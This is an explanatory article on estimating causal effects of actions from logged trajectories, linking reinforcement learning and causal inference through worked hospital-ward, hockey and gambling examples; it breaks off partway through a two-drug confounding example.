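# Estimating causal effects of actions from recorded trajectories of a Markov environment

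## Recorded trajectories, Markov environments and interventions

Estimating causal effects from recorded trajectories means using a log of past decisions to work out what an action would do if someone chose it deliberately. The log lists the situations that arose, the action that followed each one, and the results. It might come from a robot, a game-playing program, a hospital ward or a phone app that sends reminders. The average of the results recorded after an action describes the cases in which the action happened to occur. Someone considering whether to impose the action needs the average result of imposing it, which can be exactly the same or can differ even in sign.

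Reinforcement learning and causal inference both address this problem. Reinforcement learning is the part of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to choose, sometimes using data that another agent produced. Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. The two fields have similar subject matter but use different terms. An action in reinforcement learning is called a treatment in causal inference, and a state is called a set of covariates.

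### One run of an agent

Consider a program that manages a single drug on a hospital ward. Each morning it reads a patient's chart, which lists the patient as mild or severe, and it gives the drug or withholds it. It scores 1 if the patient gets through the day without a crisis and 0 otherwise. Three days with one patient might look like this:

| Day | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | severe | treat | 0 |
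| 1 | severe | treat | 1 |
| 2 | mild | withhold | 1 |

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) describe a repeating cycle in which a state occurs, the agent uses its policy to pick an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

The *state* Sₜ consists of the variables that are recorded just before the action Aₜ and that the analysis conditions on. On the ward, it is one word on the patient's chart. Unrecorded properties of the patient are not part of the state.

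The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The return from day 0 is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 with γ = 0.9, and 2 with γ = 1.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, so π(a | s) denotes the probability of choosing action a in state s. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the record, and the *target policy* is the one whose results someone wants to predict. For example, a hospital might want to predict how patients would fare if every severe patient got the drug, using records from a program that treated only 80% of severe patients.

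An environment has the *Markov property* when the current state and action make earlier history irrelevant to what comes next:

P(Rₜ, Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, all earlier steps) = P(Rₜ, Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

If the ward is Markov in the charted state, two patients who are severe this morning and both receive the drug have the same prospects, even if one was mild yesterday and the other has been severe for a week. That is doubtful for real patients. Schulte and Poupart mention the usual remedy, which is to include the history in the state, but this creates far more states, with fewer cases in each. The Markov property restricts what follows an action but not how the action came about.

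### Seeing an action and setting it

Let Y be the outcome, such as today's reward or the return. The conditional expectation E[Y | A = a] is the average of Y among recorded cases with action a, and E[Y | A = a, S = s] is the average among those that also had state s. Both are raw conditional means, taken from the record without further adjustment.

An *intervention*, do(a), sets the action to a regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. People who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who do not, so P(ill | visit) is higher than the general rate of illness. Sending a randomly chosen person to the doctor does not make them ill, so P(ill | do(visit)) equals the general rate.

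Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain an intervention with three equations. One generates the state, another generates the action from the state and noise, and the last generates the outcome from the state, the action and more noise. Intervening replaces the equation for the action with A = a and assumes that the other two stay the same. Wang and colleagues caution that they may not, since giving a treatment can change how a patient behaves or how staff measure the outcome.

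A second notation for the same idea uses the *potential outcome* Y(a), which is the outcome a particular case would have if its action were a. Each patient has a Y(1), with the drug, and a Y(0), without it, but the record can contain only one of them. The *consistency* assumption is that when a patient's recorded action is a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which equals E[Y | do(1)] − E[Y | do(0)].

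When seeing an action and setting it lead to different predictions about the outcome, the reason is usually a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, so severity has arrows to treatment and survival, and treatment has an arrow to survival. The route treatment ← severity → survival is a *back-door path*, a path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. It creates an association between treatment and survival that is not due to the drug's effect.

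Conditioning on severity blocks the path, because severity is then constant among the patients being compared. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, state the general rule, known as the back-door criterion. A set of variables suffices for adjustment if it contains nothing that the action affects and blocks every back-door path. The first requirement is needed because adjusting for a consequence of the action can hide part of its effect. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of exercise, which lowers the risk of heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. Holding cholesterol fixed therefore makes exercise look less useful than it is. Variables recorded before the action avoid this particular problem because the action cannot affect them.

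When the state meets the criterion, the effect follows from the *adjustment formula*:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₛ P(s) E[Y | A = a, S = s].

The formula averages the outcomes after action a within each state, then weights these averages by how common each state is in the whole population.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Within each severity group, who gets the drug is random.

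| Severity | Share of patients | Share treated | Survival, untreated | Survival, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The drug helps both groups. It raises survival by 0.1 among mild patients and by 0.2 among severe ones.

In a group of 1,000 patients that matches the table, 500 are severe cases and 500 are mild. Of the severe patients, 400 get the drug and 240 of those survive, while 40 of the 100 untreated survive. Of the mild patients, 100 get the drug and 90 of those survive, while 320 of the 400 untreated survive. If severity is ignored, the raw mean survival is 330/500 = 0.66 for treated patients and 360/500 = 0.72 for untreated patients, so the drug appears to lower survival by 0.06.

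The adjustment formula gives a different answer:

- E[Y | do(treat)] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75
- E[Y | do(withhold)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The effect is +0.15.

The reversal occurs because the two raw means weight severe and mild cases differently. The raw mean is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 for treated patients, four-fifths of whom are severe cases, and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 for untreated patients, four-fifths of whom are mild cases. In general, as Wang and colleagues write, the raw difference averages each arm over its own mix of covariates, whereas the causal contrast averages both arms over the same mix.

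Had the treated patients gone without the drug, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 of them would have survived, so the drug raised survival in that group by 0.18. (This exceeds 0.15 because the treated group contains more of the severe patients, who benefit most.) But 0.48 is 0.24 below the survival of the patients who actually went untreated, so the raw difference is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06.

The handicap comes from the doctors' policy, not from the drug. If they had treated 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, the raw means would have been 0.84 for treated patients and 0.48 for untreated ones, an apparent benefit of 0.36. If they had treated half of each group, the raw means would have been 0.75 and 0.60, and the raw difference of 0.15 would have been correct.

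Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a well-known example from a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 93.1% of patients with small stones, against 86.7% for a less invasive procedure, and in 73.0% against 68.8% of patients with large stones. Over all patients, however, open surgery succeeded in 78.0% and the less invasive procedure in 82.6%. The reversal arose because about three-quarters of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, had surgery, while about three-quarters of those with small stones had the less invasive procedure.

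Weighting both treatments by the overall mix of stone sizes gives success rates of roughly 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative. That five-point gap is the effect of surgery if surgeons didn't also choose treatments based on some other feature of the patient that affected success, but we can't tell from the counts whether they did.

### One action or a whole policy

So far the outcome has followed a single decision. A trajectory includes further decisions before the return is complete, so "the effect of treating" becomes ambiguous.

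One meaning of a causal effect compares whole policies. CausalDM's *Markov Decision Processes*, part of an online guide to causal decision-making, uses treating at every step versus treating at none as its basic contrast. More generally, it defines the value of a policy, V^π(s), as the expected discounted sum of the potential rewards from starting in state s and following π throughout. The other meaning compares treating with not treating at a single step, which requires specifying how later actions are chosen.

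The ward shows why. Let the survival figures in the severity table now stand for the chance of a day without a crisis, and suppose the drug also affects tomorrow's state. A severe patient becomes mild by the next morning with probability 0.5 after the drug and 0.1 without it. The effect of today's treatment on tomorrow's reward, for a severe patient, then depends on tomorrow's rule:

| Rule for tomorrow | Tomorrow's mean reward, treated today | Tomorrow's mean reward, untreated today | Effect |
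|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Treat only severe patients | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Treat everybody | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4. Today's drug raises the chance that the patient's condition is mild the next morning by 0.4. The benefit of being mild then is the gap between mild and severe patients' prospects under tomorrow's rule. If that rule gives the drug only to severe patients, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and the effect of today's drug halves, even though the drug and the patient are the same.

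An effect on later outcomes is therefore defined only relative to a *continuation policy*, the rule that chooses actions after the intervention. The effect on today's reward, 0.2, does not depend on this rule. Over both days, without discounting, treating today and never again yields 0.36 more expected crisis-free days than never treating. The whole-policy contrast between always treating and never treating is 0.51 (1.35 expected crisis-free days versus 0.84).

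Reinforcement learning notation specifies how later actions are chosen. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the action-value function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Subtracting V_π(s), the expected return from following π from the start, gives the action's advantage, which *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) interprets as the action's causal effect on the expected return. The subscript π is easy to overlook, but a Q-value quoted without it is incomplete in the same way as "the effect of treating", because the policy for later actions is unspecified.

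Designers of micro-randomised trials, which re-randomise each participant's treatment at every decision point, have to make this choice explicitly. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) contrasts treating with not treating at one decision point while following the trial's policy at all the others. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) defines the effect with no treatment in the remaining steps before the outcome. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) keeps the trial's policy for the steps before the action and lets the analyst choose a separate policy for the steps after it.

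An effect can also depend on past actions. The effect in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) averages over the treatments a participant has already had, so it depends on how often the trial gave them. Conditioning on a state that is Markov under intervention removes this dependence, but not any dependence on the continuation.

### How the actions came about

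Adjusting for severity gave the right answer because, within each severity group, chance alone decided who got the drug, although nothing in the table's columns shows this. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a shop where chance alone does not decide the manager's action, even among days with the same stock level. Each day the shop's stock is full or empty, the manager orders goods or does not, and the shop makes a profit (1) or does not (0). Unrecorded operating errors affect both the order and the profit. On days when the stock is empty and the manager does not order, the mean profit is 0.1. If the decision were set to "no order" on all empty-stock days, the mean profit on those days would be 0.82.

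The manager in this model leaves an empty shop unstocked only on days without an error, when not ordering is seldom profitable. The conditional mean is therefore wrong by 0.72, even though the analyst has conditioned on the state. The errors are independent from one day to the next, so the record still satisfies the Markov property. The bias cannot be detected from the recorded states, actions and rewards alone.

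Analysts disagree about what they must know about how the actions were chosen before they can interpret a conditional mean as an effect. Some consider it enough that the record contains the state on which the agent acted. Others treat recorded actions as confounded until someone shows otherwise. Still others prefer not to depend on such knowledge, and would randomise the action or replay the situation with the action changed.

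## The view that conditioning on the state is enough

A reinforcement learning program usually estimates the value of an action in a given state by averaging the returns that followed it. The standard formulas for this contain no do-operator. Schulte and Poupart believe many researchers share the intuition that, in common settings, these averages already measure the effects of actions. A short proof shows when this intuition is correct.

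### Deleting the policy term

The proof is a case of *identification*, which means showing that a causal quantity equals a quantity computable from the distribution of the recorded data. Let hₜ stand for everything in the record up to and including the state sₜ. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a trajectory into a factor for each action and a factor for each response of the environment:

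(1) P(trajectory) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ) P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

Line 1 holds for any process, so it uses no assumption. The next line uses two. By the Markov property, sₜ can replace hₜ in the environment's factors. And if one fixed policy π chose every action by looking only at the current state, sₜ can replace hₜ in the action factors too:

(2) P(trajectory) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

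(If the agent also consults yesterday's chart, yesterday's chart has to be part of the state.)

Now suppose someone sets the action at step k to a. The policy no longer determines that one action, so its term π(aₖ | sₖ) drops out, and everything else stays:

(3) P(trajectory | do(Aₖ = a)) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ≠ₖ π(aₜ | sₜ) ∏ₜ p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with aₖ = a.

Line 3 contains all the causal content of the proof. The deletion is valid only if p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) describes how the environment responds to an action however the action was chosen. That requires that no hidden variable influenced both the action and the response, and that intervening leaves the environment's other mechanisms unchanged. The shop described by Bareinboim and colleagues satisfies line 2 but violates line 3 because of its unrecorded operating errors.

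It remains to condition on the state at step k. The intervention comes after everything that led to Sₖ = s, so P(Sₖ = s) is the same with and without it. Write F for the product of the factors that follow:

F = p(rₖ, sₖ₊₁ | s, a) ∏ₜ>ₖ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Under the intervention, F is the probability of a particular future given s. In the record, the probability of the same future among cases with state s and action a is

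(4) P(Sₖ = s) π(a | s) F / [P(Sₖ = s) π(a | s)] = F.

The policy term cancels. The division needs π(a | s) > 0, which is the assumption of *overlap*: the agent must sometimes have taken the action in that state. Weighting each possible future by its return and summing gives the result:

(5) E[Gₖ | Sₖ = s, do(Aₖ = a)] = E[Gₖ | Sₖ = s, Aₖ = a].

F contains the behaviour policy's terms for every step after k, so line 5 describes an intervention on one action, after which that policy continues unchanged.

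In the hospital ward example, the program treats 80% of severe patients, and 60% of those treated have a day without a crisis. Treated, crisis-free cases make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of all severe cases, and dividing by 0.8 cancels the treatment rate, leaving 0.6. If the program had treated half of the severe patients, the result would still be 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6. Within a state, the policy changes how many cases are averaged but not the expected value of the average.

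### Knowing the causes of the action

Line 3 might seem to demand knowledge of everything that affects the outcome. Schulte and Poupart prove a lemma with a much smaller demand. They work with causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs that attach to each variable its probability distribution given its direct causes. Let X be a set of variables that contains all the direct causes of the action A. Then, for any outcome Y,

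P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

The proof generalises the cancellation in line 4. In the record, the probability of any full assignment of values equals its probability under the intervention times the probability of a given its direct causes. Computing a conditional probability means summing over all the variables outside X and Y. Since X fixes the direct causes of the action, the extra factor is the same in every summand and cancels between numerator and denominator.

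The lemma still holds when the policy is random. The coin flip or random number that determines a choice is an unrecorded cause of the action, but it affects other variables only through the action. Schulte and Poupart allow for such noise in a second version of the result.

Unrecorded causes of the outcome are harmless too, provided that they did not also influence the action. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove this in *WhatIf* for a robot that pushes objects whose unrecorded mass and friction affect where they end up. Given the recorded history h, the distribution of the next state after an action a is an average over these hidden properties m, weighted by P(m | h, a) in the recorded data and by P(m | h) under an intervention. If the robot's policy used only h, the choice of action gives no further information about m, so the weights are equal. They would differ if a human operator had felt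 how heavy the object was before choosing the push.

The same independence holds in the usual theory of partially observable environments, where the agent sees only part of the state, so partial observability alone does not cause confounding. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) points out that if the agent decides from its past observations and actions, its action is independent of the hidden state given that history.

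The lemma does not require the Markov property either. If a program chooses the action using only this morning's chart, the chart is the action's only cause apart from noise, so conditioning on it is enough even if yesterday's condition also affects the outcome directly. The Markov property makes the result transferable to other wards. Without it, the mean for severe patients averages over the histories of the severe patients in the record, and the same action might have a different average effect on a ward whose patients became severe in some other way.

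Schulte and Poupart illustrate the lemma with a hockey player. Near the goal, the player shoots if healthy and does not shoot if injured. A shot goes in only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each is healthy with probability one half.

The athlete's own record includes the athlete's health. Half of the shots taken when healthy and close to the goal go in, and the same would be true if someone ordered a healthy athlete to shoot from there. A coach who knows only the athlete's position also sees a success rate of one half, because the athlete was healthy for every recorded shot. But if the coach orders a shot whenever the athlete is close, the athlete will be injured for half of those shots and miss them, so the success rate will be one quarter.

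In the athlete's record, an injured player never shoots, so line 4 would divide by zero for that state. We know the quarter only from the rules of the example, and could not estimate it from any number of such records.

### Whose observations the record contains

Schulte and Poupart call a learning setting *observation-equivalent* if the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned take the same observations as input. They argue that the learner in such a setting observes every cause of the recorded actions, so the setting meets the lemma's condition and conditional probabilities are causal.

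| Setting | Example | Observation-equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Online: the agent learns from its own actions | A program that learns a video game by playing it | Yes |
| On-policy: the policy under evaluation produced the data | Estimating how well the current policy performs | Yes |
| Offline, with everything visible to both parties | Learning Go from the games of masters | Yes |
| Offline, partly hidden environment, same inputs | Learning from another program's full input log | Yes |
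| Offline, partly hidden environment, different inputs | A coach who lacks the athlete's health data | No |

The online case includes agents that store experience from their own earlier versions, since all the versions had the same inputs, and agents that sometimes pick a random action to explore. The Go example is the first phase of AlphaGo's training, in which the program learned from a fixed set of expert games. Go has no hidden information, so the learner sees the same board as the experts. For the last row, Schulte and Poupart also describe a car that learns to drive from drone footage. The human drivers braked when they saw the tail light of the car in front, but the drone data include only the positions of the cars.

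The argument for the online case is that an agent has access to the causes of its own actions. This is convincing for a computer program, because its interface defines its possible inputs and anyone with the code can list them, but it is less convincing for people. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. A person can be unaware of such an influence, so even a first-person record may omit a cause of the action.

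A log may also omit inputs that the agent used. An agent with a memory acts on its current observation and a summary of the past, so Schulte and Poupart condition on both the observation and the agent's *belief state*, its probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. If engineers log the observations but discard the memory, the log may not meet the lemma's conditions, even though the agent had everything it needed.

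The on-policy row also needs a qualification. Without knowing the athlete's health, the coach can use the record to estimate how often the athlete will score from close range by playing as before. The rate is a quarter, because the athlete is healthy half the time and half of the resulting shots go in. But if the coach notices that the athlete shoots on half of these occasions, and tells the athlete to shoot on a random half instead, the success rate drops to an eighth. On-policy data are enough to estimate the value of the whole policy, but estimating the mean outcome of each action still requires a record of what caused those actions.

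### Action values and advantages

Line 5 gives the action-value function a causal reading. When π is the behaviour policy, Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if someone sets the action to a in state s and the behaviour policy then resumes. On the ward, take a severe patient, count two days without discounting, and let the program carry on tomorrow as it did in the record, treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. A mild patient's chance of a crisis-free day tomorrow is then 0.82 and a severe patient's is 0.56. This gives

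- Q(severe, treat) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 1.29
- Q(severe, withhold) = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.986

Today's dose therefore adds 0.304 expected crisis-free days, compared with 0.36 if nobody receives the drug tomorrow.

A hospital that plans to change tomorrow's rule cannot simply average recorded returns, because the old rule produced them. It can use the Bellman equation, which builds the value of an action out of single steps:

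Q_π(s, a) = E[R | s, a] + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′).

Here π may be any policy for which the record has cases of the necessary actions. It enters only through V_π, the value of the next state. If the mean reward and the transition probabilities are causal, so is everything that the equation builds from them, and this is how Schulte and Poupart extend their lemma from single steps to Q. (Chaining one-step distributions in this way is a special case of what statisticians call the stepwise formula, or g-formula.)

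*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the Bellman equation must use interventional transition probabilities, and distinguishes the resulting value from the "naive" one computed from observed probabilities. In the hockey example, the naive value can be twice the correct one. Suppose a shot ends the attack, and the team keeps the ball near the goal half the time when the player doesn't shoot. The coach wants to evaluate a policy of shooting with probability one half, regardless of health. Let V be the value of being near the goal, in expected goals. With the observed success rate, V = ½ × ½ + ¼V, so V = 1/3. With the interventional success rate, V = ½ × ¼ + ¼V, so V = 1/6.

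An action value must be compared with a baseline to give an effect. *Direct Advantage Estimation* defines the causal effect of action a on a quantity X in state s as E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]. There are often more than two actions and no obvious baseline among them, so the definition compares each action with what would normally have happened. When X is the return, this difference is the advantage. According to the paper, the definition doesn't need interventions because it considers fully observable environments, where there are no confounders.

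Advantages are easy to misread because what "normally" happens depends on the policy. For severe patients on the ward, V is 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × 0.986, or about 1.229. Treating has an advantage of only 0.061 because the program already treats four severe patients out of five, so giving the drug is close to what would have happened anyway. Withholding has an advantage of −0.243. The effect of the drug compared with no drug is the difference between the two advantages, which is again 0.304.

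Advantages do have a practical benefit, which is that they can change less than Q-values when the policy changes. The same paper shows this with a chain of states. At each state the agent chooses up, for a reward of 1, or down, for a reward of 0, and both choices lead to the same next state. Suppose there are three steps and no discounting. The Q-value of going up at the first step is 2 if the agent later goes up half the time, and 3 if it always does, although the first choice affects only its own reward. The advantage of going up is 1 − π(up | s) in both cases. In general, the advantage depends on the later policy only until the action stops affecting the value of future states. The paper also reports that when an agent was trained on a small version of the game Breakout, its advantages changed less from one policy update to the next than its Q-values did.

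This stability disappears when actions lead to quite different futures. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, notes that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, purely because it changed the choice made at a later step. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) accordingly gives two definitions of the effect of a single intervention in an AI agent's run, one with randomised interventions at the later steps and one with no later interventions.

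### Selecting on success

Like the back-door criterion, the second version of Schulte and Poupart's lemma excludes from the conditioning set any variable that the action affects. Coarse time stamps can make such variables hard to identify. If a car's log records braking and the car's own brake light in the same time step, an analyst may mistake the light for part of the state that the driver responded to.

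A more tempting mistake is to condition on success, by selecting the runs with a high return and looking at what the agent did in them, rather than at what return followed each action. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a network to predict the next action from the state and the return that eventually followed. To choose actions, one gives the trained network the current state and a high return.

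Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show with a gambling game why this fails when chance affects the outcome. The game has one state and three actions, and the logged policy picked among them at random. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. Their figures imply the following for 300 runs:

| Action | Runs | Runs with return 1 | Mean return |
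|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 100 | 0 | −5 |
| Second gamble | 100 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Safe action | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The last column conditions on the action and gives its effect correctly, so anyone who reads it picks the safe action. Selecting only the runs that returned 1 leaves 150, of which 100 took the safe action and 50 took the second gamble. An agent that imitates these runs takes the second gamble a third of the time, and its expected return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17.

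The selection has removed every losing bet. In the full record the second gamble succeeds half the time, but among the selected runs it always does. More data would not help, because the proportions in the table would stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of the game, its best average return was −0.02. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, reached the maximum of 1.

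Selecting trajectories by their returns confuses good actions with luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) separates the two by splitting a trajectory's return into the average return from the starting state, the advantages of the agent's actions, and luck. The luck at each step is the value of the state that came next minus the expected value of the next state given the action. In the gambling game, the average return under the random policy is about −2.17. A run that took the safe action and a run that won the second gamble both return 1. For the safe action, this is −2.17 plus an advantage of 3.17, with no luck. For the second gamble, it is −2.17, minus 0.33 for a choice slightly worse than average, plus 3.5 of luck.

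Some facts about a whole trajectory are safe to condition on. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a target if and only if, given the history and the actions, knowing that a run met the target doesn't change the environment's transition probabilities. In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails this test, but "took the safe action" passes it. Their method sorts trajectories into groups that carry no information about the environment's chance events, then replaces each run's return with the average return of its group. It scored 1 on the gambling game. On a simplified version of the game 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for Decision Transformer and 0.70 for Conservative Q-Learning.

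An early draft of that theorem wrongly assumed that, in a Markov environment, it would be enough to check the transition probabilities given only the latest state and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the entire history. Conditioning on a later event in a run can make earlier steps informative about one another, so data that were Markov may no longer be Markov after the conditioning.

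### Questions asked in hindsight

Some questions condition on the outcome, such as "It failed; would the other action have worked?" Schulte and Poupart call this a *hindsight* question and distinguish it from a *what-if* question, which includes the action taken but not its result.

When the record contains the causes of the action, conditional probabilities are enough to answer what-if questions. Learning which action the agent took then adds no information about the situation, so the expected outcome of the alternative action is its ordinary conditional mean. In the hockey example, the coach's record omits a cause of the action, the player's injury. Half of the recorded shots near the goal went in, and a quarter would go in if the coach always ordered a shot. But if the player has just held back, he is injured, and a shot would have had no chance of scoring.

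Conditional probabilities are not enough to answer hindsight questions, even for the athlete. A healthy player close to the goal has a 50% chance of scoring, because the player cannot tell whether the goalkeeper is injured. Suppose the player holds on to the puck and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must be injured, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing how goals come about and that the goalkeeper's health does not change between the two moments.

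Without such knowledge, a perfect record can leave the answer completely open. Suppose a severe patient on the ward received the drug and had a crisis, and the family asks whether the patient would have been fine without it. The record shows that 60% of severe patients have a crisis-free day with the drug and 40% without it. Here are two ways in which the patients could be divided:

| | Fine either way | Fine only with the drug | Fine only without it | Crisis either way |
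|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug never harms | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The drug harms some patients | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both rows give 60% with the drug and 40% without it, so the average effect is 0.2 in each. In the first row, every treated patient who had a crisis would have had one without the drug too, so the answer to the family is no. In the second row, none of them would have, so the answer is yes. A randomised trial of any size would produce the same two percentages for both rows, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

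Yang and colleagues prove the general point with two models that give each action the same distribution of results but differ in its effects on individual cases. The probability that switching actions does harm and the regret over an action already taken both depend on how the outcomes of different actions are related in a single case, but the record contains only one of those outcomes. For their robot, Yang and colleagues infer the missing outcomes from a physics model that keeps the mass, friction and random disturbance the same when the action changes. Their answers about individual pushes are only as reliable as those assumptions, even if the model predicts the average result of each push well.

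## The view that recorded actions are confounded until shown otherwise

Epidemiologists rarely know every cause of the actions in their records. In a factory, people in poor health tend to leave, which ends their exposure to whatever the factory emits. The workers with the longest exposure are therefore unusually healthy, which can make a poison look harmless. Adjusting for employment status doesn't solve the problem if the poison caused some of the illness that made people leave. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) showed that standard analyses can underestimate the harm with or without this adjustment. Robins used a new method to reanalyse the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, and found an increase in deaths overall and from lung cancer that the standard methods had missed.

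Robins's work led to a large literature in biostatistics on *dynamic treatment regimes*, which are rules, or policies, for adjusting a treatment to a patient's progress. Andersen and Zhao (2025) observe in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* that most papers in this literature begin by assuming no confounding, whereas most work on Markov environments begins with a state that someone has already chosen. The two traditions agree on the mathematics. If the record contains every cause of the actions, as Schulte and Poupart's lemma requires, then the biostatisticians' assumption holds too. The traditions differ on what an analyst may conclude without an argument for that assumption. In Robins's tradition, the analyst can then report an association but not an effect.

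### The stepwise formula

Let Lₜ stand for whatever is new in the record just before action Aₜ, and let Y be the final outcome. A target policy g picks each action from the record so far, and Y(g) is the outcome a case would have under g. For two steps, the *stepwise formula*, or g-formula, is

E[Y(g)] = Σ P(l₁) P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) E[Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂],

where the sum runs over all values of l₁ and l₂, and a₁ and a₂ are the actions that g prescribes. Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, explain how to compute it by simulation. Draw a first observation from the record and apply g's action. Then draw a second observation from the recorded cases with that observation and action, apply g again, and draw an outcome from the cases that match the whole history. The average outcome over many such runs estimates E[Y(g)].

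The formula is valid under four assumptions, which *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) lists as standard:

- **Consistency.** If a case's recorded actions are the ones g would have prescribed, its recorded outcome is Y(g).
- **No interference.** One case's actions do not affect another case's outcome. This fails on a ward where treating one patient's infection protects the patient in the next bed.
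- **Sequential ignorability.** At each step, given the recorded past, the action is independent of the outcomes that each possible action would produce.
- **Overlap.** Whenever g could lead to some history, the record includes cases in which g's next action followed that history.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the first three assumptions give the recorded conditional distributions a causal meaning, and overlap determines which policies an analyst can evaluate with them.

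Gill and Robins's proof is short. Consistency allows Y(g) to replace Y on the right-hand side of the formula. The rest works backwards from the last action:

1. Σ P(l₁) P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) E[Y(g) | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂]
2. = Σ P(l₁) P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) E[Y(g) | l₁, a₁, l₂], by sequential ignorability at the second step
3. = Σ P(l₁) E[Y(g) | l₁, a₁], by averaging over l₂
4. = Σ P(l₁) E[Y(g) | l₁], by sequential ignorability at the first step
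5. = E[Y(g)], by averaging over l₁.

With more steps, the same two moves repeat until no actions or observations remain.

Causal estimates from recorded actions depend mainly on sequential ignorability. It holds by design in a sequentially randomised experiment, where every action is chosen at random with probabilities that depend only on the recorded past. In other settings, it has to be justified by an argument from outside the record. Gill and Robins prove that for any distribution of recorded data, one can construct potential outcomes that satisfy both consistency and sequential ignorability. They welcome this result because it means that reasoning about potential outcomes puts no restrictions on the data. But it also means that no record could contradict the assumption, so even the shop manager's log is compatible with it, although hidden errors influenced the orders.

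The argument therefore has to come from knowledge of the subject. In the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) suggest that experts studying HIV treatment would insist on recording at least the patient's symptoms, viral load and CD4 count (a measure of immune health). They add that nobody can be certain such a list is complete.

How much the list must include also depends on the target policy. In one of Hernán and Robins's examples, an unrecorded clinic visit affects both the first treatment and the next CD4 measurement, and the measured count has no effect of its own on health. The record is then enough to predict the result of a fixed treatment schedule, but not the result of treating only patients whose count is low. The latter depends on how the first treatment changes the measured counts, and the clinic visit confounds that effect.

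### Two drugs that do nothing

Even when sequential ignorability holds, an analyst can get the wrong answer by putting all the actions into one regression. Suppose a ward gives a first drug, A₁, to a random half of its patients. Half of all patients also have an infection, U, that nobody detects. The next morning, patients have a fever, L, if they took the drug or have the infection, so L = max(A₁, U). The staff give a second drug, A₂, to 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without. Later, all the infected patients and no others develop a complication, Y, so Y = U. Neither drug affects complications.

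Among 400 patients, the expected numbers are:

| First drug | Fever | Patients | Received second drug | Complication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 180 | 0.5 |

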